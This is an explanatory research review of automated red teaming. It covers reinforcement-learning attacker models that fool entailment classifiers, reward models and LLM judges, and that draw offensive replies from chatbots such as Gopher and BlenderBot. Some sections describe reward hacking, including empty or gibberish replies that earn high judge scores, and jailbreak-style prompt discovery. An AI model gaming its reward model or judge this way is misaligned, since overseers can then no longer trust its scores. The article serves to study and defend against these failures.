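The target was a public classifier with 355 million parameters, trained on MultiNLI, a large collection of premise–hypothesis pairs. In May 2021 it was the most popular entailment classifier on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The attacker model was tiny by comparison, with three layers, and started from random weights. It trained on its own samples and on all the hypotheses in MultiNLI. The reward was a weighted sum of three terms:

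- the probability of "entailment" according to the target, with a weight of 0.5
- the log-likelihood of the sentence under a language model, with a weight of 5
- a penalty for repeated tokens, also with a weight of 5

For comparison, the researchers trained a second attacker model, first with maximum likelihood on the same hypotheses and then with a mixture of maximum likelihood and the policy gradient. They drew one hypothesis for each test premise and counted how often the classifier chose "entailment". They repeated this with more and less random sampling to compare the two methods at equal variety.

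Soft Q-learning did better than policy gradient at every level of variety. The policy-gradient model had collapsed, and more random sampling produced hardly any new sentences. One of that model's outputs, a fragment made of a pronoun and a verb, got the label "entailment" with 90.48 per cent of the test premises. The soft Q-learning model built sentences around a long hyphenated name made from the names of two saints. One of them, which states that the person with this name is this name, got the same label with 97.40 per cent of the premises.

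Judging by these two sentences, the collapse cost the universal attack only about 7 percentage points.

It is less clear that the classifier was wrong 97 per cent of the time. A statement that something is itself is true whatever the premise, so a logician could defend the label. I expect most people would call it neutral next to a premise about bicycles, but Guo and colleagues report no human labels. They also don't separate the effect of the name from that of the sentence's form, which could be done by testing an ordinary name in the same sentence and the saints' names in a sentence that clearly doesn't follow from the premise. The experiment does show that the premise hardly affected the label when this hypothesis was used.

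Guo and colleagues tried the sentence only on the classifier they attacked. Another of their experiments produced something like a second case, apparently by accident. In that experiment, the model read a premise and wrote a hypothesis. It earned a reward if a different classifier, built to withstand adversarial examples, labeled the hypothesis as entailed, meaning that it follows from the premise. A version trained with only the single-step equation wrote a single token, apparently the same one for every premise. The classifier still labeled 94.8 per cent of these outputs as entailed, compared with 96.2 per cent for the full method's real sentences. Both classifiers are RoBERTa models of the same size, so this is little evidence about other designs.

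### From choosing a label to steering a language model

A universal attack can also be a fixed rule for transforming inputs. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, used such rules to make a classifier do a different task. In one test, a classifier that sorts questions by type had to sort surnames by language, with "location" standing for Scottish and "human" for Portuguese. The rule replaces each letter of the surname with a word from the classifier's vocabulary, chosen according to the five letters around that position. With black-box access to labels only, they trained the rule by policy gradient, using a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

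The best rule trained this way sorted 93.5 per cent of surnames correctly, compared with 99.7 per cent for a rule trained with gradients. A small network trained directly on surnames got only 71.5 per cent right, which suggests that the rule used what the classifier had learned. But a gradient-trained rule also reached 93.1 per cent with an untrained convolutional network, so in some cases the rule itself may account for much of the accuracy.

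Guo and colleagues moved from classifiers to language models in their topic-control experiment. The attacker model, here a prompt generator, receives one of seven topics, such as science or religion, and writes a short prompt. A program puts the prompt in front of one of 20 neutral openings, and a small version of GPT-2 continues the text. A classifier then scores the continuation for relevance to the topic, and a language model scores it for fluency.

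The table shows how often the continuations were on topic.

| Maximum prompt length | Maximum likelihood plus policy gradient | Soft Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 64.3% | 60.8% |
| 10 tokens | 65.4% | 70.6% |
| 15 tokens | 71.7% | 74.6% |

Soft Q-learning did best only with the longer prompts, and by a small margin. Learning from its own samples mattered more, since accuracy with five-token prompts fell from 60.8 to 44.5 per cent without them. Many of the prompts were strings of topic words, because the reward scored the continuation and not the prompt.

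In this experiment the target is the language model that writes the continuation. The classifier, which was the target before, now evaluates that continuation. If a researcher replaces the topic classifier with a toxicity classifier, the same setup searches for prompts that lead a language model to write toxic text.

### High scores that a reply hasn't earned

Since 2025, much of the work on fooling classifiers has targeted judges, the models that score other models' replies. Developers train chatbots using a *reward model*, which takes a user's message and a reply and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the reply. Others use a general language model to grade replies. In both cases, a policy trained to raise the score may learn to produce replies that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

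*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses nearly the same setup as the topic experiment. A trained model writes a preamble, a second language model with fixed weights answers after reading it, and a judge's score is the reward. The preambles raised scores more than existing methods did, and they still worked when the researchers used other answering models and judges. But a preamble might also improve the answer, so a higher score isn't necessarily the judge's mistake, and anyone who attacks a judge needs some way to tell when it is.

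The simplest way to get the same label every time is to submit a reply with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this by accident while training a model to answer questions. A judge model received the question, a reference answer and the trained model's reply, and labelled the reply correct or incorrect. The replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, until the trained model wrote only opening phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The judge kept labelling them correct. As with the entailment classifier, one fixed text got the positive label almost regardless of the rest of the input.

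Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty replies of this kind, including single punctuation marks, on other judges. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66.2 per cent of the time on average, GPT-4o 10.4 per cent and Claude 4 0.7 per cent. To repair a judge with 7 billion parameters, they added 20,000 opening sentences, labeled as wrong answers, to its 160,000 training examples. It then accepted none of the ten replies on those questions, though it still accepted a single colon 2.9 per cent of the time on another question set. Training a new attacker model against the repaired judge would be a harder test than reusing the ten known replies.

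Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacker model on purpose and used a second reward model to detect undeserved scores. For a message $x$ and a reply $y$, the attacker model's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ is the second model's. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary replies to the same message, and $C$ ensures that a reply below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The researchers set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, so training mostly favours replies that the second model rates as terrible but the target still rates above average. In a test with simulated preferences, the success rate fell from 92.9 to 16.4 per cent when the two scores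 were weighted equally, and to zero when the threshold was removed.

People then compared the attack replies with other replies to the same messages. An attack succeeded if the target gave the higher score to the reply that people considered worse.

| Target | TextFooler | Ordinary training, continued too long | Trained attacker model | Flaw it found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% | Replies that repeat the user's message |
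| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% | Gibberish in the middle of a long reply |
| Nemotron 340B | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% | Missing punctuation |

These rates come from only 50 samples per method, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between reward models, so each model seems to have its own flaws. When a language model, Llama 405B, made the comparisons instead of people, the success rate against Llama-Nemotron fell from 83 to 24 per cent. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks fooled this judge too.

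They also used the attacks for adversarial training, adding about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary reply marked as better than an attack, and retraining the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack stopped working. Chatbots could then train against the repaired reward model for two to three times as many steps before quality declined, although their peak quality improved only a little. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training, and adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse.

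A second reward model can't expose a flaw that it shares with the first. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that reward models often share flaws because they learn the same biases from the same data. In their tests, when a user disputed a correct answer, a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B gave in 67.6 per cent of the time after ordinary training, 47.6 per cent with Bukharin and colleagues' method and 36.4 per cent with Beigi, Jin and colleagues' method. The latter trains a detector on the reward model's internal activations and cuts the reward for replies that the detector flags.

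*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a second model by making every attack obviously worthless. The attacker model writes ordinary text, and a fixed table replaces each token with another before the text reaches the reward model. The result is gibberish, but the attacker model still controls which gibberish. Training uses GRPO with no KL penalty. An attack counts as successful if the reward model scores it higher than GPT-5's answer to the same message.

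Against a Skywork reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark, all 800 test replies succeeded. Their average score was 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never succeeded, and the attacker model's output succeeded only 1.1 per cent of the time before training. So the reward model doesn't give high scores to all gibberish, and reinforcement learning had to find the kinds that work. A chatbot developer who keeps a KL penalty is unlikely to run into such replies by accident. This is a reason to keep the penalty, since the scores seem to mean little for replies far from ordinary text.

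In mathematics, scores can be checked against an answer key. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Policies trained on these scores alone reached rewards above 0.9 on competition problems but solved fewer than 4 per cent of them.

Tiwari and colleagues also looked for a universal attack, using gradients instead of reinforcement learning, and it worked on only some of the targets. A string of 100 tokens raised one small model's average score for flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and it worked almost as well on problems from the following year. On a larger model from the same family, the best string raised the score only from 0.29 to 0.35. On a third model, from another developer, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. They think the attack failed on this model because a solution's score is that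 of its worst step, so improving one step isn't enough.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains an attacker model to write wrong solution steps that a reward model accepts. An ordinary program checks whether each step is wrong by comparing it with a reference solution. The attacker model loses a point for a correct step, gets nothing for a wrong step that the reward model catches, and gains only when the reward model accepts a wrong step. The reward model is trained at the same time and gets a point for each correct verdict. The program's check removes the need for a second reward model, but it works only for problems that come with a reference solution.

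## A language model trained to draw offensive replies from a chatbot

Guo and colleagues rewarded a prompt generator when a classifier labeled GPT-2's continuation as on topic. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used a similar method with a classifier for offensive language and a far larger target model. Their attacker model wrote opening questions for a conversation with a chatbot, and its reward rose with the classifier's confidence that the reply was offensive. Unlike jailbreak prompts, the questions didn't have to request anything harmful.

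### The chatbot, the attacker model and the judge

The target was Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, acting as a chatbot. Each conversation began with a page of text that described a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant and gave a sample exchange. Gopher had no special training for this role.

The attacker model also started as Gopher. Geoffrey Irving, who supervised the research, gave one reason in an interview with Filan (2022), *16 - Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*: a good attacker needs information about its target, and a model that attacks itself already has it. If Gopher has memorized somebody's email address, the attacker model may have enough information to ask about that person, an advantage that an outsider without Gopher's weights lacks.

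The judge was a smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, fine-tuned on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) describes how crowdworkers produced these data by chatting with a bot, trying to make it say something offensive, and marking each of its replies as safe or unsafe. The data contain about 5,800 dialogues with 79,000 utterances, 40 per cent of them labeled offensive, according to *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025). Given the conversation, the judge returned a probability $r$ that the reply was offensive, and the reply counted as offensive if $r$ was at least 0.5.

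### Four ways to write the questions

Perez and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three simpler methods. Each one builds on results from an earlier one.

For zero-shot generation, the researchers gave Gopher the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it generate the first item. They cut off everything after the first question mark and discarded texts without one. They collected 500,000 different questions by random sampling, and the chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7 per cent).

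**Few-shot generation.** The prompt now also contained five of the zero-shot questions as examples. The researchers drew these at random with a weight of $e^{r/0.1}$, where $r$ is the score of the reply, so a question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one whose reply scored 0.1.

**Supervised learning.** They fine-tuned Gopher on 90 per cent of the successful zero-shot questions, about 16,600 texts. They stopped after one pass through the data so that the model's questions wouldn't lose too much variety.

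**Reinforcement learning.** Perez and colleagues started the attacker model from the supervised model and trained it with advantage actor-critic (A2C). Like PPO, A2C is a policy gradient method that uses a learned prediction of the reward as its baseline, but it doesn't limit the size of each update. A small network on top of the attacker model, the *critic*, makes a new prediction at every token. To save memory, they froze the first 64 of Gopher's 80 layers, but they still had to spread the training over 128 of Google's TPU machines.

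### What the reward favors

The reward for a question is

$$R = -\log(1 - r)$$

or −3 if the text contains no question mark. Since every valid question earns at least 0, the attacker model always does better by writing a question.

The reward curve is steep near the top: going from $r$ = 0.9 to $r$ = 0.99 adds 2.30 to the reward, as much as going from 0 to 0.9. This favors questions that can draw replies with scores near 1, even if such replies are rare. Suppose question A always gets a reply that scores 0.6, while question B gets a reply that scores 0.99 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. A's average reward is 0.92 and B's is 1.15, even though A succeeds four times as often. If the reward were $r$ itself, the averages would be 0.60 for A and 0.25 for B. The steep curve is useful if the judge gives its highest scores to the worst replies, but harmful if it sometimes gives inoffensive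 replies scores near 1, because the attacker model then gets a large reward for a false alarm.

The training loss combines A2C with a KL penalty, and the reference model is the supervised one:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{KL}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{A2C}}$$

Perez and colleagues tried $\alpha$ = 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. Dividing the loss by $1-\alpha$ gives the objective that Korbak and colleagues analyzed, with $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Their formula for the best policy multiplies a question's original probability by $(1-r)^{-1/\beta}$ before rescaling. The table gives these factors.

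| Judge's score $r$ | Reward | Factor at α = 0.4 | Factor at α = 0.35 | Factor at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 32 | 72 | 215 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 1,000 | 5,200 | 46,000 |

The small step from 0.4 to 0.3 makes the preference for a near-certain success 46 times stronger. These factors are only a guide to the real experiment, because the chatbot can answer the same question in different ways and training may stop before reaching the best policy.

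### More offensive replies and fewer kinds of question

To compare the methods, Perez and colleagues took 2,598 questions from each, because the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data contain that many opening questions written by people. Self-BLEU here ranges from 0 to 100, and higher values mean more repetition. The last column shows the share of three-word sequences that are unique.

| Questions from | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word runs |
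|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human crowdworkers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

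With the strongest penalty, reinforcement learning beat the supervised model by 5 points and lost almost no variety. The next weaker penalty doubled the success rate but nearly halved the share of unique word sequences. At $\alpha$ = 0.3, 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible". Most of them asked, in varying words, what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and it often replied that it would spy on people or do something else it shouldn't.

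Zero-shot questions had already exposed this weakness before reinforcement learning. When Perez and colleagues sorted the successful ones into 100 clusters by wording, one cluster asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible or free from rules and consequences. Others asked about embarrassing moments, or about favorite things in ways that invited a vulgar answer. Most of the trained attacker model's questions resembled those in one of these clusters. Such narrow output is useful for measuring how badly the chatbot can do on a known weakness, but the 18,444 failures found with zero-shot questions would be more useful for listing its weaknesses. Hong and colleagues later tried to prevent this narrowing by rewarding novelty.

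Few-shot generation takes less compute and can succeed nearly as often as the mildest version of reinforcement learning, with $\alpha$ = 0.4. Perez and colleagues repeated it with a 7-billion-parameter Gopher, drawing the examples almost entirely from the highest-scoring questions. This attacker drew offensive replies 13.4 per cent of the time, and its questions were much more varied than those from reinforcement learning, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7. But 36.1 per cent of its questions were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5 per cent for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is therefore worth using to reach very high success rates, or to succeed with less offensive questions.

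The crowdworkers' 11.7 per cent is weak evidence of how often people could have drawn offensive replies from Gopher. They wrote their questions for other chatbots. They could also adapt over a whole conversation, but only their opening questions counted here.

### Offensive replies to harmless questions

For a chatbot, insulting a polite user is a different fault from returning an insult. In the few-shot set, offensive questions drew an offensive reply about 35 per cent of the time, and harmless questions about 6 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised the rate for harmless questions too. The following rates come from the breakdowns that Perez and colleagues published, in which the judge decided which questions were harmless.

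| Questions from | Harmless questions | Share of these that drew an offensive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 97.7% | 3.2% |
| Few-shot | 92.9% | 5.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 86.5% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 81.1% | at least 29% |
| Human crowdworkers | 64.4% | 4.8% |

Perez and colleagues print the breakdown in the third row under $\alpha$ = 0.3, but its numbers add up to the totals for $\alpha$ = 0.4. The totals for $\alpha$ = 0.3 still show that more than half of the offensive replies followed questions the judge considered harmless. Offensive replies made up 42.3 per cent of the total, and only 18.9 per cent of the questions were offensive. Even if every offensive question had drawn an offensive reply, at least 23.4 points of the 42.3 would have come from harmless questions.

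Some of those replies had little to do with the question. When asked how it had felt on first hearing about a project, the chatbot called humans stupid. Other replies expressed a wish to get rid of humanity. Testers who write only provocative questions are likely to miss such cases, and more than a third of the crowdworkers' questions were offensive. Perez and colleagues also listed the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, and 37 of those phrases did not appear in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data.

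Perez and colleagues traced some replies to Gopher's training text. One joke about dyslexic people occurs there 546 times, so a developer could remove it before training the next model. They also suggest blocking phrases that often appear in harmful replies, putting examples of good answers in the chatbot's opening text, and training the chatbot to make its original bad replies less likely.

For other kinds of harm, Perez and colleagues kept zero-shot or few-shot generation and changed the prompt or the judge. A program searched the replies to the original 500,000 questions for runs of 13 words copied from the training text and found them in 1,709 replies. Asked 100,000 questions about phone numbers, the chatbot gave a phone number in 3,206 replies. Of the 2,790 different numbers, 479 occurred in the training data. About 200 of these belonged to helplines, which the chatbot sometimes recommended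 in the wrong context. In another case it gave out a hospital's number as its own. Another test put the names of 918 groups of people into the same question templates, to find groups that the chatbot discussed more offensively than others. The chatbot was often offensive about majority groups such as white men, which they attribute to the wording of its opening text. None of these tests needed reinforcement learning, which adds little except a higher failure rate when a large random sample already contains thousands of examples of even a rare failure.

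### Errors in the judge and gaps in the questions

The classifier that counted the offensive replies also supplied the reward. It was 84.5 per cent accurate on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. It flagged only 3.7 per cent of the zero-shot replies, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary replies can't have been very high, but false alarms could still make up a sizable part of that 3.7 per cent. In one of the replies it scored as most likely to be offensive, the chatbot suggests that killing Hitler as a baby would have improved the world, which only some readers would object to.

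The judge made a stranger error when the researchers used it to score the questions. It labeled 3.5 times as many questions offensive as replies. In its training data, a person always spoke first and the bot second, and the people were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive, so the judge had learned to associate the first message with offensiveness. When Perez and colleagues put "Hello" before each question, making the question the second message, the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5. If a bias like this had gone unnoticed, an attacker model trained on the judge's scores could have exploited it.

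Irving told Filan that the method doesn't need a very accurate judge, as long as it misses few harmful replies. A developer can lower the cutoff until the judge flags nearly everything suspicious, then have people check the flagged cases. This seems right for a fixed pool of zero-shot questions but is less reassuring for reinforcement learning. An attacker model that finds one type of false alarm will fill the pool with copies of it, and reviewers will spend their time rejecting the same mistake. Lowering the cutoff also has limits, since a judge for hate speech won't flag misinformation at any reasonable setting.

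The attacker model writes more questions about some topics and groups of people than others. Perez and colleagues tried to make up for this by generating hundreds of thousands of questions, though large samples help much less after mode collapse. They also advise developers to examine small clusters of failures as well as large ones, since a failure that is rare in testing may be common in use. If no question draws an offensive reply, the developer has evidence of low risk only for questions like those in the test.

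### Repeating the experiment with other models

Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone could download. The attacker model was a version of GPT-2 with about 770 million parameters, the main target was the chatbot BlenderBot, and the judge was a public classifier trained partly on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. They used PPO with a KL penalty and three times the original reward:

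$$R = -3\log(1 - r)$$

Scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 now give rewards of 2.08, 6.91 and 13.82. Tripling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by three, so a given KL penalty constrains this attacker model much less.

They also trained two versions of the supervised model, one on successful zero-shot questions and one on successful few-shot questions, then trained each further with reinforcement learning.

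| Questions from | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.67% | 37.00 |
| Few-shot | 14.7% | 39.48 |
| Supervised, on zero-shot questions | 3.71% | 45.02 |
| Supervised, on few-shot questions | 42.05% | 50.96 |
| Reinforcement learning after zero-shot training | 4.15% | 38.81 |
| Reinforcement learning after few-shot training | 68.91% | 59.48 |

The starting point mattered far more than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 27 points from the strong start but by less than half a point from the weak start, probably because the weaker model wrote too few successful questions to learn from.

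The trained attacker model that reached 68.91 per cent wrote lines with little variety. One sexually explicit word appeared in 83 per cent of them, and it was already frequent in the few-shot questions. As with Gopher, reinforcement learning amplified an existing theme. But a crude reply to a sexually explicit question is much less surprising than the weakness that the Gopher attack exposed by asking about invisibility.

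Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, tested the reinforcement learning method on a 2-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, and measured success with judges not used in training. They limited prompts to six tokens and counted each successful prompt once. Of 200 prompts, 11 to 12 per cent succeeded according to the separate judges and 10 per cent according to the training judge, so the attacker model had not benefited from false positives specific to the training judge. Their own basic method, which uses gradients through the target and the judge, did benefit from such false positives. Its success rate was 71 per cent with the training judge and 33 per cent with a larger judge given the same text.

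A version of the gradient method with a term for realistic wording reached 86 per cent with the larger judge, far ahead of reinforcement learning, but it needs the weights of both target and judge. Its prompts were also hard to read. Two of the researchers rated them 2.29 for coherence and 4.13 for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the prompts from reinforcement learning 5 for coherence and 1 for toxicity, the best possible scores, but these prompts were repetitive. The first 200 contained 22 successes, and the next 200 added only two.

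Besides the KL penalty, limits on which weights could change may have helped keep these attacker models' output readable. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented the basic method and several successors, with GPT-2 as both attacker and target. In a version with a novelty reward, removing the KL penalty alone changed the results little, but removing it together with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights, made them much worse. Such limits seem to keep an attacker model near its starting point, and the 64 frozen layers in Perez and colleagues' experiment may have done the same.

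All of these success rates come from targets with little or no training to avoid offensive replies. When Wichers and colleagues trained LaMDA to prefer safe replies and repeated the attack, reinforcement learning succeeded with 0 to 1 per cent of its prompts, while the basic gradient method still succeeded with 18 to 20 per cent. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that models trained with human feedback became harder for people to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The 42.3 per cent rate for Gopher comes from a 2022 chatbot whose main protection was a page of instructions, so it can't be applied to chatbots that have had years of safety training.

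## Training an attacker when no test for harm exists yet

Perez and colleagues could train a classifier to detect offensive replies because other researchers had already labeled thousands of examples. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that red teaming is less useful when such a classifier already exists. The developer can use it to block bad replies or clean the training data, so finding more output that it would catch adds little. The method Casper, Lin and colleagues propose starts without a classifier and builds one along the way.

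### What a filter leaves unsolved

Testing with a ready-made classifier is still useful, because a filter that blocks a reply leaves the user without an answer and the chatbot has to try again. Hong and colleagues point out that retrying takes a lot of computation and may never produce a reply that passes. If a prompt draws a bad reply 95 per cent of the time, the chatbot needs 20 attempts on average to get past a perfect filter. Hong and colleagues would rather find such prompts before release and retrain the target.

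The failures also help explain what went wrong. Perez and colleagues, for example, traced an offensive joke to the training text. Some judges are too slow to run on every live reply but can still be used in testing. The filter also needs training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters for a chatbot's inputs and outputs that were trained partly on attacks generated by automated red teaming.

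None of this helps with a failure that no classifier recognizes yet, which is the case that interests Casper and colleagues.

### Building the judge first

The first step is to explore what the target writes. Casper and colleagues sample a large number of its outputs and represent each one by the target's internal activations at the last token. They group these vectors into clusters with the K-means algorithm and draw sentences from every cluster, because a plain random sample would consist mostly of whatever the target writes most often.

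In the second step, people read the sampled sentences, decide what counts as a failure and label each sentence. The researchers add paraphrases to balance the classes and train five classifiers on the resulting data, all based on the pretrained model RoBERTa.

Only the third step uses reinforcement learning. It trains the attacker model, GPT-2-large, with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update.

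The reward combines the classifiers' confidence that the target's output is harmful with the cosine distance between the prompts in a batch, measured using the target's own embeddings. Suppose a large batch contains $k$ unrelated prompts in equal numbers, each at a distance of 1 from the others. Two prompts drawn at random then differ with probability $1 - 1/k$, so the average distance is 0 for one repeated prompt, 0.5 for two, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. The distance term therefore strongly discourages collapsing to a single prompt but gives little incentive to go beyond a few patterns. It also ignores earlier batches, whereas Hong and colleagues later compared each prompt with all previous ones.

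### Toxic text from GPT-2-xl

The first experiment tested the procedure on toxic text, a failure that is easy to measure. Casper and colleagues sampled 80,000 sentences from GPT-2-xl (1.5 billion parameters) and labelled them with an existing toxicity classifier instead of human labellers. A sentence counted as toxic if the classifier gave it a toxicity probability of at least 0.1, and under 1 per cent of the sentences met this threshold. The five new classifiers trained on these labels correctly classified 76 per cent of the toxic sentences and over 99 per cent of the non-toxic ones in held-out data.

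The researchers then trained two attacker models in separate runs. On average, 31 per cent of the target's outputs in response to the attackers' prompts were toxic. The prompts were milder than the outputs. They were mostly about men and women, homosexuality or the police, and contained many repeated words.

The 31 per cent was measured with the existing classifier, which didn't supply the reward, so the attacker models hadn't merely found quirks of the five new classifiers. But those five learned from the existing classifier's labels and may share its mistakes. The rate also isn't comparable with Perez and colleagues', because it uses a cutoff of 0.1 and theirs used 0.5.

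Without the term for spread, the attacker model repeated two common words almost exclusively, and none of the outputs were toxic. This is odd because mode collapse normally ends on text that earns a high reward. Either these prompts fooled the five classifiers or the training got stuck, and Casper and colleagues don't report which. The fall to 0 per cent is probably specific to their setup, because when Hong and colleagues attacked a smaller GPT-2, reinforcement learning drew about as many toxic outputs without a term for variety as with one.

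### False statements from GPT-3

In the second experiment, Casper and colleagues looked for false statements by a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They prompted the model for interesting facts, then discarded the 15 per cent of outputs that least resembled factual claims and any that contained pronouns or numbers. Contractors who had passed a six-question test labeled 20,000 of the remaining statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The researchers added the third label after seeing the outputs, because many were opinions or were too vague or obscure for a typical person to judge. The labels followed popular belief, so the false statement that camels store water in their humps counted as true.

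Two people labeled each statement in this dataset, CommonClaim, as true, false or neither. They agreed on 60.5 per cent of the statements. For 27.7 per cent, only one of them chose "neither", and for 11.7 per cent, one said true and the other false. The combined labels were 60 per cent true, 22 per cent false and 18 per cent neither. Casper and colleagues counted true–false splits as "neither", so these splits make up about two thirds of that category.

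Classifiers trained on these labels recognized 90 per cent of the true statements in held-out data, 44 per cent of the false ones and 19 per cent of the rest. They classed 30 per cent of the sampled statements as false. If they also caught only 44 per cent of the false statements in that sample, about two thirds of the statements they flagged weren't false according to the human labels. Casper and colleagues argue that accuracy matters less than whether the classifier gives a suitable reward.

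To test that, they repeated the attack with two other sets of classifiers. They trained one set on CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 claims labeled true or false, and the other on the CommonClaim statements, but with labels from ChatGPT.

| Source of labels | False statements recognized | Sampled statements classed as false | Outputs classed as false under attack | Typical output under attack |
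|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonClaim (people) | 44% | 30% | 74% | Text about US parties, Obama and Russia |
| CREAK | 75% | 61% | 95% | Abuse and descriptions of violence |
| ChatGPT | 63% | 17% | 76% | Abuse or strings resembling program code |

The CREAK classifiers gave the highest rewards to text that was neither true nor false. An insult makes no factual claim, but a classifier with only two labels must label it true or false. The CommonClaim classifiers did not classify the published examples as false.

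Casper and colleagues credit the "neither" label with making their classifiers harder to fool. The results with ChatGPT's labels count against this explanation. Classifiers trained on them had the same three labels and recognized 58 per cent of the "neither" statements, but the attacker model still fooled them. The human labels may have made the difference, because ChatGPT's labels matched them for only 54 per cent of the statements.

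I'm also not convinced that the 74 per cent consists mainly of false statements. Nobody labeled the attack's outputs, and many of the published examples break off in mid-sentence or turn into gibberish. In the training data, no statement labeled false mentioned Republicans and only one mentioned Democrats. Casper and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had generalized to politics, but classifiers that have seen almost no political text may be wrong about it. Human labels on a few hundred outputs would have shown whether the classifiers were right.

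Without the diversity term, 61 of 100 prompts were identical. Even with it, most of the published prompts from each run follow one or two sentence patterns.

The filtering objection also applies at the third step, because by then the team has a classifier and could filter with it. Casper and colleagues suggest doing this, and they count the labeled data and the classifier as results in their own right. On that view, much of the value comes from people reading the outputs and deciding what counts as a failure, before any reinforcement learning.

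### Why the attacker model may fool the judge instead

An attacker model trained on a judge's verdicts can get more reward from false alarms than from real failures. Suppose the attacker gets a reward of 1 each time the judge flags the target's output, and the judge catches 90 per cent of real failures. A prompt that makes the target fail half the time then gets an average reward of 0.45, ignoring false alarms on the other outputs. A prompt that always produces a harmless output the judge wrongly flags gets 1, so training favors it. Some researchers fool judges this way on purpose, but here it is an unintended result of training.

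Even before training, false alarms can outnumber real failures. If $q$ is the share of attempts that really succeed, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge flags and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that it flags, then the share of flagged outputs that are real, called the judge's precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{q\,s}{q\,s + (1-q)\,f}$$

*Agentic Security* (2026) uses this formula to explain why most of the many successful jailbreaks a tool reported in one test were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates $s$ at 0.9 and $f$ at 0.3 for the simple pattern-matching judges that come with most such tools. If half of all attempts succeed, 75 per cent of the flagged outputs are real jailbreaks. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, only 3 per cent are. The same judge's flags therefore become less reliable as targets become safer. Reinforcement learning can lower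 the precision further by raising $f$.

Whether an attacker model finds such prompts depends partly on luck. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments that used faulty judges to train models to reason. In one, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed, and 88 per cent of the false positives were empty answers. Casper and colleagues show examples from only two runs per set of classifiers, which is too few to rank the sets by how easy they are to fool.

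### How often judges are wrong

Many researchers now describe the failure in words and ask a language model to judge whether it occurred, so they don't have to label examples. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) rewards an attacker model this way for a wide range of goals, and measures success differently at test time than in training. But because the judge needs no labels, researchers can also start using it without checking its judgments.

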